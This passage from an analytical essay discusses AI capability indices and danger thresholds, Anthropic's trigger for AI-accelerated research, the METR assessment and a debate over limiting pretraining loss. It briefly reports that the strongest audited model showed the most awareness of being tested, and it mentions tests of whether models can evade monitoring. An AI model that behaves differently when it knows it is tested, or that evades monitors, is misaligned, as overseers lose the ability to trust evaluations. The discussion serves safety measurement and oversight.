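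These dates count against the strong claim that dangerous abilities arrive all at once, but they are weak evidence about how many dimensions there are. The companies chose where to put the thresholds, High in biology need not be as difficult as High in cybersecurity, and a cautious company may declare a threshold reached before it is sure. Widely spaced thresholds on a single dimension would produce the same sequence as separate abilities. The difference between Astra and Sol also fits a single dimension if Sol is the weaker model and the AI-research threshold lies between them. Two models that clearly reached the same thresholds in opposite orders would be better evidence for separate abilities.

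### What one index can trigger

Anthropic built its version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical model places benchmark difficulty and model ability on the same scale, even though most models have taken only some of the tests. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began.

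Anthropic uses this ratio to rule out a problem. If general ability isn't rising faster than before, AI probably isn't speeding up AI research very much. If it is, Anthropic has to investigate why. In this case it was rising faster, so Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic relied on this evidence, rather than the ratio, to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

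Outsiders can check only part of that evidence. Anthropic left details of the research advances out of the system card, though it gave more to external reviewers. METR later studied the question with much greater access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

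A trigger based on slopes also assumes that each point on the index represents an equal improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. Suppose the best scores in four successive years are 100, 110, 120 and 140. The yearly gain in points doubles in the last year, but if the step from 120 to 140 is no greater an improvement than the step from 110 to 120, progress hasn't sped up. The models rank the same whether or not it has.

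Epoch AI considers its scale linear in theory. It reports that, when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. That gives the points some meaning outside the index, but the match may not hold at higher scores. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the strongest models precisely, and Anthropic found that its result was sensitive to which benchmarks it included.

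For a specific hazard, a developer can use a general index at most to decide when to begin direct tests. With a correlation of 0.875, about 5 percent of models with a general score 0.9 standard deviations below the average crossing point would already have passed a danger threshold in biology (1.645 × 0.48 / 0.875). A developer who accepts that risk could start testing there, but nobody knows the crossing point in advance. The margin is also three times the standard deviation among leading models in the earlier example, so nearly all of them would need testing.

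A low score on a general index does not rule out dangerous abilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index does not.

A single number can also be used more strictly, as a limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Loss is useful for this because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

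Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that a limit on loss would have three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Based on the figures for OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

The second is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a score on a general index would usually mean selling a worse product or lying about it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also worry about gaming, but they think a limit on loss would be better than none and could form part of a wider system.

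Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models found less misbehavior in those with stronger pretraining. Scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the strongest model also showed the most awareness of being tested.

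Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. All of these are mainly meant to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight. They would not reveal a sudden gain in biology or cyberattacks, so developers still need separate tests and thresholds for those abilities.
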